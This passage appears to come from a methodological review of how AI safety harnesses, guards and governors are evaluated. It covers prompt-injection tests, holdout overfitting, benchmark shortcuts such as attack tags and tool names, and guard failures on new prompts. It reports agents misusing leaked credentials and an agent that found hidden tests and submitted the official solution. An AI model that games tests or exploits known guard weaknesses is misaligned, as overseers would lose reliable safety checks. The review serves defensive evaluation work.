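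Khan and colleagues read the second round's failures and found that some were scoring errors. The test asked for a one-sentence summary of a message that contained an injected instruction. GPT-5.3-Codex often mentioned the instruction in its summary without following it, and the judge model counted this as a successful attack. Khan and colleagues changed the judging rule so that quoting or summarising an instruction counts as safe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detection, also scores such replies as safe.

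Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the algebra for this kind of error. If attacks truly succeed at rate *α*, the judge reports on average

*measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)*,

where TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successful and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

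If *α* is zero, the measured rate consists entirely of false alarms. That is close to what happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, which followed no injections on the holdout items in any condition when scored with the corrected judge. In the second test, its measured injection rate had been 18% without the harness and 10% with it. This apparent benefit probably arose because the harness changed how often the model mentioned the injected text, not how often it obeyed it. The finding on Haiku held up, since its injection rate still fell from 10.0% to 0.0%.

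A judge revised after its developers have read the failures is also a tuned component and needs the same treatment as a revised governor. Khan and colleagues applied the new rule to every condition and drew new items, so the comparison within the holdout is fair, but comparisons between the holdout and earlier tests are not. The earlier comparisons between models are also uncertain, because each model judged the other's replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that different judge models agree only moderately on individual replies, so it reports its results under several judges.

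The holdout consisted of 290 items that no earlier step had used, and each model answered them once per condition. With the harness, unsafe replies to the 215 attack items fell from 6 to 1 on Haiku and from 5 to 4 on GPT-5.3-Codex. Of the 75 benign items, Haiku refused 21 with and without the harness, while GPT-5.3-Codex went from 10 refusals to 4. The harness therefore no longer looked harmful on either model, and GPT-5.3-Codex improved mostly in usefulness. Again, none of the differences was significant (the smallest *p*-value was 0.09).

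### A candidate rejected over one dev item

Before the holdout run, Khan and colleagues wrote four redesigns, all of which failed the dev check. Gen3d came closest to passing. It reduced Haiku's total dev failures from 23 to 21 but increased its unsafe replies from two to three. They included gen3d in the holdout run for comparison only, and it matched or beat version 12 on every overall measure. GPT-5.3-Codex gave no unsafe replies with gen3d and four with version 12.

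They still didn't adopt gen3d. Choosing it because of its holdout score would have turned the holdout into a dev split, and the evidence was also weak, since a difference of four to none gives *p* = 0.125.

The rejection shows how noisy a dev check is when failures are rare. Suppose a parent version averages two unsafe replies on the dev split and chance affects each version's count independently. A new version that is exactly as safe would have a higher count, and so fail the check, about 40% of the time. One that is twice as unsafe would pass about 27% of the time. Running both versions on the same items makes the comparison more reliable, but a single item can still change the result.

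A stricter statistical rule accepts fewer useless changes but rejects more useful ones. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit to an agent's instructions only if it fixes reliably more items than it breaks. An edit that fixes eight items and breaks none passes the basic test, but one that fixes five and breaks three does not. ZayxShawn tested a similar rule on small models, using 40 dev items and one planted improvement. When every change that raised the dev score was kept, each run accepted three or more changes, and 30% to 42% of these brought no gain on 120 fresh items. The stricter rule accepted only the planted improvement.

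That improvement was large, however. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) found that a paired significance test on 40 tasks accepted a real gain of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, while a rule that accepted any higher score did so in 96%. Khan and colleagues say that a significance test would need far larger dev splits than was feasible for them. In their position, the practical choice is to use the dev check as a filter for obvious harm and estimate safety on new data.

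### Six models and one harness

For the fourth round, Khan and colleagues ran version 12 unchanged on six models with 300 new items, 225 of them attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that led to unsafe replies.

| Model | No harness | Spotlighting only | Version 12 | *p*, none vs version 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 0.036 |
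| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.210 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 0.648 |

Only the two models with the highest unsafe rates improved significantly. That is plausible, since they had the most room to improve, but the statistical evidence is weak. Khan and colleagues ran eighteen such tests, and at the 5% level eighteen tests would produce about one false positive on average by chance alone. Each model also answered each item only once per condition. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) shows how a single run can mislead in a comparison of coding harnesses. Three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in one run, but a repeat on the same tasks, taken alone, would have suggested a real difference between them.

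In the six-model run, spotlighting alone made little difference on the two weak models, so most of the reduction in those models must have come from the written safety prompt. The recommendation to use only spotlighting, which suited the two original models, would have been wrong for the weak ones.

The keyword rules contributed little. Attack items they flagged were no less likely to end in an unsafe reply than items they missed, and they flagged only 4 of the 25 harmful agent tasks. When the rules find nothing, version 12 tells the model that no sign of harm was detected and that it should complete the task, so harmful requests that the rules miss also get explicit permission. This problem is worse with disguised text, where the rules miss almost every attack. Removing or rewording that permission made all four models tested refuse more benign tool tasks, by 4 to 28 percentage points. Khan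 and colleagues adopted a reworded version without running their own two-model dev check on it.

### Checking each model separately

Changes to a harness that do no visible harm on the model used for tuning can also make it less safe on a weaker model. In a study by So and colleagues, an agent's notes sometimes contained another person's login details, and four overlapping safeguards told it not to use them. As long as one remaining safeguard is enough, deleting another causes no harm that an acceptance check can detect. In one run, a check that examined every harm task in its batch accepted three deletions in a row. With the final harness, the agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs on the original model and 57.5% on the weaker Qwen3-30B.

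More data doesn't necessarily help if the check measures only task success. In a second environment, So and colleagues made one safeguard reduce task completion by a known amount. A significance test kept all six harnesses safe with batches of 20 tasks, but all six became unsafe with batches of 40, because the larger batches made it possible to detect the real increase in success rate from deleting the safeguard.

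Some harnesses carry over to other models. *MoMHa* (2026) optimised harnesses for accuracy, safety and length on Claude Haiku 4.5, then ran them unchanged on 12 other models. Most kept their advantage over harnesses from a rival search method, and the gain was larger in safety than in accuracy. However, that result is averaged across ten domains, which can hide a model that gets worse, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with Enmo Safety. Li and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 needed only a light policy and two checks, while GLM-5 needed several hard blocks. A developer who changes the model should therefore repeat the safety test, with and without the harness, before relying on the old result.

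### The "Genome" Governor and its 92 records

The Governor in *Your Agent Has a Genome* warns an agent when its pattern of steps looks bad. It aims to make the agent finish more tasks, and Deng reports no measure of harm. The case is still useful because the rules kept changing during the evaluation.

Deng's statistics cover 347 records, but the rules began with 92 records from before deployment. Deng computed the correlation between success and each of eight features, such as the share of exploring steps, and kept the features with a correlation above 0.1 in either direction. Deng then tried a range of thresholds for each remaining feature and chose the one that gave the largest difference in success rate between records above and below it.

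Both steps can turn chance patterns into rules. With 92 records, a feature unrelated to success has about a one-in-three chance of passing the 0.1 cutoff, so we would expect two or three of eight useless features to pass. Choosing among thresholds introduces selection bias again, and the sweep favours extreme thresholds that leave few tasks on one side. If 11 of the 92 tasks failed, roughly the failure rate that Deng reports before deployment, a threshold with just four tasks on one side, two of them failures, would show a gap of 40 percentage points.

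Deng deployed the Governor on 31 March 2026. The agent succeeded in 88.1% of 101 tasks over the four days before and 94.3% of 246 tasks over the four days after. Deng doesn't state whether the 92 records are among those 101 tasks. An overlap would be a limited problem, because the 246 later tasks would still be new to the original rules.

The later revisions are a bigger problem. Deng raised the limit on consecutive exploring steps from 8 to 12, lowered another threshold because its rule almost never fired, and switched off a rule against long tasks. Deng says these changes were responses to production data, and at least the last one drew on all 347 records, so the discovery and evaluation data were not fully separate. Deng also did not test any frozen version separately. In the reported results, the rule against long tasks still fired in 43 of the 246 tasks, so the 94.3% seems to describe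 a version earlier than the final one.

All 43 tasks in which the discarded rule fired succeeded, which does not fit Deng's claim that the rule was hurting performance. A better reason for dropping it is that 97.4% of tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded, so length was a poor sign of trouble. This was not apparent from the 92 early records.

### Before and after deployment

The rise from 88.1% to 94.3% corresponds to 12 failures in 101 tasks before deployment and 14 in 246 after. A chi-square test gives *p* = 0.047, or 0.078 with the Yates correction for small counts. The Governor applies the corrected test at the 5% level to determine whether a rule is helping, and its own overall effect would not pass that test.

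Even a significant difference wouldn't show that the Governor caused it. *How to study improvement interventions*, a guide to research designs in healthcare, explains that a before-and-after study without a control group can't separate the effect of a change from a trend that was already under way. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* describes another problem, regression to the mean. If a developer installs a governor after an unusually bad few days, results will tend to improve whether or not the governor works.

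Deng froze the system prompt, tool definitions and skill templates during the eight days, so changes to these can't explain the results. Tasks averaged 22.2 steps before deployment and 14.0 after, and token use fell by 44%. Deng argues that the Governor cut out wasted exploration, but acknowledges that the design can't rule out the possibility that the user set simpler tasks in the second half of the week.

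A comparison within the later period is even less informative. The agent succeeded in 96.4% of the 193 tasks in which a rule fired and in 86.8% of the 53 in which none did. But many of the rules can fire only after a long sequence of steps. One requires 12 exploring steps in a row, so a task that fails at step four is always counted in the group without a warning. Medical researchers call this *immortal-time bias*. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* explains that patients must survive until their treatment starts, so those who die early count as untreated and the treatment looks better than it is. Tasks in which the 12-step rule fired succeeded 98.6% of the time, barely above the 97.4% for all tasks longer than 15 steps, so a rule that had no effect could have produced similar numbers.

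Randomisation would remove these problems. The software could flip a coin at the start of each task to decide whether the Governor is active, and count every outcome under that assignment even if no rule fires. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes the same principle for clinical trials. If the Governor were not revised during the trial, about 650 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 88.1% to 94.3%. Collecting them would take roughly 15 days at the rate Deng collected records.

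## Audits of guard benchmarks and reused test sets

Enmo Safety took its tuning and test items from the same six public benchmarks, and many developers of safety layers do something similar. A held-out score from a public benchmark is informative only if the held-out tasks differ enough from the tuning tasks and a safety layer can't score well on them for reasons unrelated to safety. Several researchers have inspected agent benchmarks and guards to see whether these conditions hold.

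### Holdouts in agent benchmarks

An early survey in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) covered 17 agent benchmarks, nearly all of which measured capability rather than safety. Seven had no held-out tasks. Developers planned to add new tasks to two of these and indicated no plans for a holdout in the other five. Kapoor and colleagues consider the lack of held-out tasks a bigger problem for agents than for language models alone, because agent benchmarks usually have only a few hundred tasks and a developer can write knowledge of them directly into the agent's code. In principle, a table of stored answers could score 100% on many of these benchmarks.

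One audit used the rule that the more general the claim about an agent, the more the held-out data should differ from the tuning data. The auditors often had to guess how general a benchmark was supposed to be.

| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| It handles one fixed kind of problem | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| It handles one task even when conditions change | Examples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
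| It handles any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| It works across domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

By this rule, the developer of a governor for one company's email assistant could test it on new emails from that company. A developer who claims that a guard works for any tool-using agent has to test it in domains that were not used in tuning.

Kapoor and colleagues use WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, to illustrate the problem. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next best. Its developers had written policies for WebArena's specific tasks. To open a user's profile, for example, the agent added a fixed ending to the site's address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. This design was reasonable for tasks known in advance, but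 the score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on other websites. A safety rule that blocks one named file has the same weakness.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed scoring in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, and an agent passed them by leaving the bookings unchanged, so a governor that blocked every action would pass them too.

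Even a properly held-out test set fails if the agent can read it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a programming task in which the agent found the official solution and the hidden tests in its workspace, then submitted the official solution. An automated search for a safety harness could do the same, so EvoSafeHarness kept its test tasks where the search code couldn't reach them.

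Some evaluators now look for such problems routinely. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) uses language models to search agents' logs for shortcuts, and it also runs the same general-purpose harness on three benchmarks. *Owner-Harm* (2026) evaluates its safety system partly on a benchmark that the paper's author built after rounds of optimising that system, and the paper states that this is not a held-out test. On AgentDojo, which other researchers built, the full system blocked only 4 of 27 injection tasks.

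Safety benchmarks also rank models differently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on Kendall's *W*, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but a developer who tunes a safety layer on one benchmark can't assume that it will do well on another. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, so they can't detect a layer that achieves it by blocking everything. For example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that always answering "unsafe" beat five of the models tested on R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise risks in records of agents' behaviour.

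### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, falling from 56.2% to 49.7%.

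Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that lets most prompts through scores much higher on the public set. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges below allow for any number of correct answers on the ten new harmless prompts.

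| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| A program that blocks everything | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

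LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy but caught roughly the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains most of its drop. The mix doesn't explain the results for Qwen3Guard or WildGuard, which caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, much too small to account for Qwen3Guard's drop.

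One possible explanation is that the guard's training data included the public prompts (contamination). Another is that its developers made choices that suited public benchmarks without training on the prompts. Both are plausible because some of the public prompts date from 2022 and 2023, but Young did not examine the guards' training data and acknowledges that the results can't establish contamination.

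Young also wrote the new prompts to be less explicit than the public ones, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Difficulty varies widely even among public prompts. The ten guards together made errors on between 9% and 28% of prompts in the JailbreakBench categories, but on 57% of those in a public collection of real jailbreaks. Some of the labels are also debatable, although the annotators agreed closely on them. One new prompt that Young presents as hard to detect asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many people would ask this for good reasons, so a guard that allowed it would not obviously be wrong.

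A fairer test would separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effect of its being new. Researchers could write new prompts in the style of the public ones, and rewrite public prompts in the new style. A guard that had memorised the public prompts would do badly on new ones even in the familiar style, while one that relied on explicit wording would do badly on the rewritten prompts. Young's study shows that a guard can score well on public prompts and still be poor at detecting less explicit requests, but it lacks this comparison, so it can't explain why.

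Young recommends making generalisation the main measure of a guard, in place of overall accuracy. The size of the gap alone would be a poor measure, because random guessing would produce no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a small gap, but it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misjudged a third of the harmless ones. A better argument for it is that it caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard did.

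*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data, and a score of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but protectai-v2 is designed to detect injected instructions, and these JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. Judging them is a different task, so the detector could have failed without having memorised anything.

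### Tool names and tags as shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts a benchmark's labels but isn't what the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) looked for shortcuts in data from *ToolSafe*. For *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) divided agents' runs on AgentDojo and AgentHarm into single steps and labelled each one. They also trained a guard, TS-Guard, to judge each step before the agent carries it out.

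The audit reports *F1*, a score that combines how many unsafe steps a guard catches with how often its alarms are right:

*F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)*.

Here TP is the number of unsafe steps flagged, FP the number of safe steps flagged, and FN the number of unsafe steps missed.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a deliberately crude predictor for the 1,220 AgentDojo steps. It memorises whether each tool's steps are usually safe or unsafe, and ignores the user's request, the history and the details of the action. In cross-validation with all of AgentDojo's domains mixed together, it had an F1 of .901. TS-Guard scored .862 on the same steps, and none of the seven other models that Mou and colleagues tested scored above .723. The predictor had an advantage because, unlike TS-Guard, it learned from AgentDojo's own labels. Even so, a predictor that ignores what the agent is trying to do should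 not be able to score so well.

When the researchers instead held out one domain at a time, such as banking or travel, the F1 fell to .495. Most of the steps involved tools that appear in no other domain:

| Steps in the held-out domain | Unsafe steps flagged | Safe steps wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name seen in another domain | 137 of 143 | 64 of 68 | .797 |
| Tool name not seen before | 0 of 209 | 0 of 800 | .000 |
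| All | 137 of 352 | 64 of 868 | .495 |

The predictor labeled every step with an unfamiliar tool "safe" and flagged nearly every step with a familiar one. It could barely tell safe steps from unsafe ones, with a balanced accuracy of .508, where guessing gives .500. Its F1 of .797 was fairly high only because two thirds of the steps with familiar tools were unsafe.

The fall to .495 doesn't predict how real guards would perform, since a guard can read the description of a tool it has never encountered. The .901 is more worrying because it came from a cross-validation procedure that many developers would trust. The procedure kept all the steps of one interaction together but left the same tools on both sides of the split, so a guard could learn which tool names are usually unsafe and appear to understand risk.

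Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether guards use such cues by changing one at a time. AgentDojo's attack template puts a tag around the injected text. Every unsafe step has this tag in its history, but so do 321 of the 868 safe steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. This difference doesn't prove that the tag caused the blocking, because the tagged steps also differ in other ways.

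The researchers took 64 tagged steps, half of them safe, and gave Haiku several versions of each. Rewording the tag lowered the blocking rate by 8.3 percentage points, and replacing tool names with meaningless codes raised it by 11.5 points. Changing only the spacing, which served as a placebo, lowered it by 1.6 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. Its accuracy was 73% on the original steps, 82% with the reworded tag and 62% with the coded names.

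The same edits changed GPT-5.6 Luna's results by only 0.0 and 1.0 points, so a shortcut in the data doesn't mean that a particular guard relies on it. The edits also change the meaning of the input to some extent. The new tag states more clearly that the text comes from an untrusted source, and a guard may reasonably be more cautious about a tool with a meaningless name. A developer can run this kind of test on a finished guard with little effort.

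### Counting steps or whole interactions

On the AgentHarm data, the result depends on whether each interaction or each step counts as one case. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps each, while the 125 benign ones average 1.65. Counting every step equally therefore gives the average harmful interaction more than four times the weight of the average benign one.

Suppose a guard classifies two harmful interactions of eight steps each and four benign interactions of one step each. It flags all sixteen harmful steps, but also two of the four benign steps.

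| Measure | Counting each step equally | Counting each interaction equally |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases flagged | 16 of 16 | 2 of 2 |
| Benign cases wrongly flagged | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| F1 | 32/34 = .94 | 4/6 = .67 |
| Balanced accuracy | .75 | .75 |

The guard makes the same decisions in both columns. Its false alarms affect half of the benign tasks, but they look rare when counted by step because the harmful interactions are long. Balanced accuracy doesn't change here because it gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, however many there are of each.

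TS-Guard's F1 also falls, from .902 when each step counts equally to .719 when each interaction does, while its balanced accuracy rises slightly, from .754 to .776. The lower F1 doesn't mean that the guard is worse than it seemed, because its lead over the trivial rule of flagging every step grows from .066 to .184. That rule would have an F1 of .836 when steps count equally and .535 when interactions do.

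The right unit depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know how many tasks the guard will disrupt needs to count tasks. Neither of the audit's counts measures whether the guard prevents harm, because one missed step can be enough to cause it. A guard that flags seven of eight steps in a fraud scores well on both counts, even if it misses the payment. Measuring prevention requires running the agent with the guard in place and checking the outcome.

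How a benchmark treats borderline labels matters as much as which units it uses. Mou and colleagues rated each step safe, controversial or unsafe, and their main results count controversial steps as unsafe. On AgentHarm, 315 of the 525 steps counted as unsafe are controversial. Counting them as safe instead lowered TS-Guard's F1 from .902 to .559, below GPT-4o's .639.

### ToolSafe's check for leakage

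Mou and colleagues did hold out whole sources of data. They trained TS-Guard on AgentAlign, a dataset for safety training, and on three of the ten domains in Agent Security Bench (ASB). They tested it on AgentHarm, AgentDojo and the other seven ASB domains.

Mou and colleagues then checked whether the test steps resembled the training steps too closely. They used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers, and measured the *cosine similarity* between lists, which is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. For each test step, they found the most similar training step, comparing the user's request, the tool descriptions or both. They treated a similarity below 0.9 as evidence of no leakage. The highest similarity was 0.861 with requests and tool descriptions combined. With requests alone it was 0.920, but only 1.5% of the AgentDojo steps reached the cut-off.

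The check supports separating the domains. In the ASB training data, the average similarity between a step and its nearest neighbour was 0.994, largely because steps from the same run share a request and a set of tools. Splitting individual steps at random would have put near-copies of many test steps into the training data.

But the check compares only requests and tool descriptions. It leaves out the action that the guard has to judge and the interaction history, which contains any injected instructions. An email task and a banking task could look unrelated even if both contained the same attack template. The check also can't detect a shared convention for labelling or for describing harmful tools. In the ASB data, the names and descriptions of about half the attack tools openly indicate that the tools are malicious. A guard trained on three ASB domains could learn this style of description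 and recognise it in the other seven.

The results are consistent with this. TS-Guard's F1 was 32 points higher than the next-best model's on ASB, but only 14 points higher on AgentDojo and 4 on AgentHarm, neither of which supplied training data. The larger lead on ASB could also reflect real skill at recognising harmful tools from their descriptions, which Mou and colleagues found other guards struggled to do. Either way, the AgentDojo and AgentHarm results are better evidence of how TS-Guard would do elsewhere.

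A similarity check can't show how often the developers looked at the test results. ToolSafe's published data has training and evaluation splits but no dev split. If the developers used the evaluation data to choose between training methods, the scores would have selection bias even if no test step resembled a training step. The check also doesn't cover the underlying language model's training data, which may have included the public benchmarks.

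### Little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

Reusing a test set does not always cause much overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and co-authors (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. They followed the original image collection procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing classifiers on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

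The classifiers stayed in nearly the same order on the new test set, and a one-point improvement on the old test set went with an improvement of more than one point on the new one. If reuse had caused overfitting, later classifiers would have gained less on the new test set, because their developers had seen more results from the old one. Recht and co-authors concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress on the old ones was real.

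*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public part of the test data, while a private part, used once, decided the final ranking. Scores on the two parts were usually close. The exceptions tended to be contests with small test sets, or with public and private parts that were not random samples of the same data.

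The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. Three agents attempted one public case and one newly generated case from each of 41 families of engineering problems. All three scored at least as well on the new cases (averaging 0.973 to 1.000) as on the public ones (0.951 to 0.973). This is evidence against memorisation of the public cases, but the agents scored near the maximum on both sets, and one generator produced all the cases.

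Whether the same holds for safety layers depends on why so little overfitting occurred. One reason is that the test sets were large. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error for a classifier with 75% accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points. With 100 agent tasks it would be 4.3 points, about 22 times as large, and selection bias grows in proportion to the standard error. Most agent-safety benchmarks are too small to benefit from this. Hu and Tang's prompt-tuning experiments showed the effect of size directly, with scores from 16 items overstated far more than scores from 256.

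Another reason is that the image classifiers Mania and colleagues measured were similar to each other. Similarity also limits the bias in a sweep over penalty weights or thresholds, but it protects little when a developer edits rules by hand. For example, two versions of a governor may agree on 99 of 100 tasks and disagree on the last because the developer read that task before writing the new rule.

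The number of possible answers may also be part of the explanation. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a random change to a classifier rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. A guard usually has only two verdicts, so changing a wrong one always corrects it. This can't be the main explanation, though, because many Kaggle contests also had only two categories.

The most important difference is probably how developers use the test results. An ImageNet researcher who sees a disappointing score might redesign the network and retrain it on more than a million separate images, which gives little opportunity to fit particular test images. A Kaggle entrant sees a score but not the hidden answers, and knows that private data will decide the winner. The developer of a safety layer can write a rule from the full record of a failed test and rerun that test. Neither the ImageNet study nor the Kaggle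 study examined this kind of editing.

Their findings are therefore most relevant to a developer who compares a modest number of settings on several thousand tasks and sees only total scores. That developer may lose little by reusing the test set. The experiments on automated search and prompt tuning are more relevant to a developer who has a few dozen tasks and a governor with editable rules, and several of those experiments found substantial overfitting.

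ImageNet accuracy also fell by more than ten points without any sign of overfitting from reuse, even though the researchers tried to reproduce the original data. A safety layer could lose as much on new tasks even if its developers had never looked at the test split. The ImageNet classifiers kept their order, but among the nine guards for which Young reports both scores, the one with the best public score came fifth on the other. A developer can't rely on the ranking from an old setting to choose the best guard for a new one.

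## Tests on unseen domains, policies and evaluation formats

A random split tests a governor on new tasks from a familiar environment. The tools, attack templates and labelling rules stay the same, so a good score is evidence only about similar tasks. A *group holdout* keeps a whole domain, tool set, policy or game out of tuning. The two designs can produce very different results on the same data. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's shortcut audit, holding out one domain at a time cut the tool-name predictor's F1 almost in half.

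A group holdout reduces the sample size to the number of groups. Suppose a governor passes its test in three unseen domains, drawn roughly at random from all the domains where people will use it. If it would fail in a share *p* of all those domains, the chance of three passes is (1 − *p*)^3, so the 95% upper limit on *p* is 63%. Adding tasks to each domain makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't change that limit. Lowering the limit below 20% would take passes in 14 out of 14 domains.

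### Unseen games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which an agent earns points by choosing from a list of actions. Each action is labeled for whether it involves killing, deception or other violations. The benchmark reserves 30 games for testing. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this split to test a safety layer that changes an agent's choices without retraining it.

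They trained a separate agent on each test game to earn as many points as possible. They also trained 15 classifiers, one for each kind of harm or power-seeking, on scenarios from the training games only. The safety layer then mixes the two sets of preferences over actions:

*π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)*.

At *α* = 0 the agent acts as trained, and at *α* = 1 the classifier alone determines its actions. The agent had been trained on the test games but the classifiers had not, which is the right setup for testing whether the safety layer works on unseen games.

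The table gives averages over ten test games. Points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100. Each steered agent targets one attribute, so the killing column comes from an agent steered away from killing. The last column is the average over all the steered agents.

| Agent | Points | Killing | Deception | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
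| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Same agent, *α* = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 79 | 100 |
| Same agent, *α* = 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 102 | 98 | 106 |

Steering at *α* = 1 halved killing compared with random play, so the classifiers clearly learned something that carries over to new games. But that agent earned no more points than the random one, and its total violations were only 5% lower. The last row shows a method from the benchmark's creators, which penalises harm while the agent trains. It kept nearly all the points and had only slightly more violations than the steered agent at *α* = 0.5. The advantage of steering is that it works on an already trained agent.

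Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the 30 test games because training an agent on each takes hours. They dropped the two games with more than 2,000 scenarios, then picked ten that covered the attributes broadly, leaving out any game that lacked one of the ten violations under study. They used the test games' labels to make this selection but not the steering results, so it didn't favour the method. However, the averages describe games with a wide range of violations, which affects how far they generalise.

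They also tested *α* only on the ten test games, reporting six values between 0.2 and 1, and left the choice of the best value to future work. A developer who picks *α* = 0.5 from those results is using the test games as a dev split. The resulting bias is probably small, because points and total violations both fall steadily as *α* rises and no value stands out by luck. Choosing *α* on a few training games would have removed the doubt, but it would have required training agents for those games too.

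Ten games is also a small sample. Steering at *α* = 1 reduced average trespassing from 197 to 83, but the reduction was not statistically significant because the original agent's trespassing varied so much between games.

A game-level split keeps the format constant, because every MACHIAVELLI game presents a passage of text and a list of choices, and the labels follow the same definitions. The test therefore doesn't show how the classifiers would handle an agent that writes its own commands. False alarms would also do more harm with a payments agent than in a game, where one loses the player a few points. The killing classifier caught 94% of the choices that involved killing, but its F1 of .203 implies that only about one in nine of the choices it flagged involved killing. A governor that blocked whatever such a classifier flagged would mostly block legitimate actions.

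### Unseen policies

A governor that has to enforce its customers' rules needs to be tested on policies not used in tuning. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a guard for chat responses. The guard converts each written policy into a small set of directions in its text representation space. For each policy, it scores a response from 0 to 1 by how strongly the response points along that policy's directions. The response's *coverage* is its highest score across all policies.

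Five public datasets, each with its own list of harm categories, supplied 77 policies. In the *leave-one-taxonomy-out* test, Bei and colleagues trained the guard on four datasets, removed the fifth dataset's policies from it, and measured coverage on the fifth dataset's test split, repeating this for each dataset. The AUC, here a measure of how well coverage ranks unsafe responses above safe ones, averaged 0.930 in this test, compared with 0.958 when training included all five datasets.

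The AUC measures only how the scores rank actions, but a governor has to block at some threshold. Suppose safe actions score between 0.1 and 0.3 in one domain and unsafe ones between 0.6 and 0.9. In a second domain, safe actions score between 0.4 and 0.6 and unsafe ones above 0.8. The AUC is a perfect 1 in both, but a threshold of 0.35, which makes no mistakes in the first domain, would block every safe action in the second. Bei and colleagues note that good separation doesn't mean one threshold will work for every taxonomy.

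An unseen taxonomy may also contain familiar harms. All five datasets deal with harmful chat content, and two of them, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, come from overlapping research teams. Holding out either one leaves the other in training. Bei and colleagues prove that a guard's coverage carries over to a new policy to the extent that the new policy is close to one the guard already has. A rule that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval probably isn't close to any of the guard's 77 policies.

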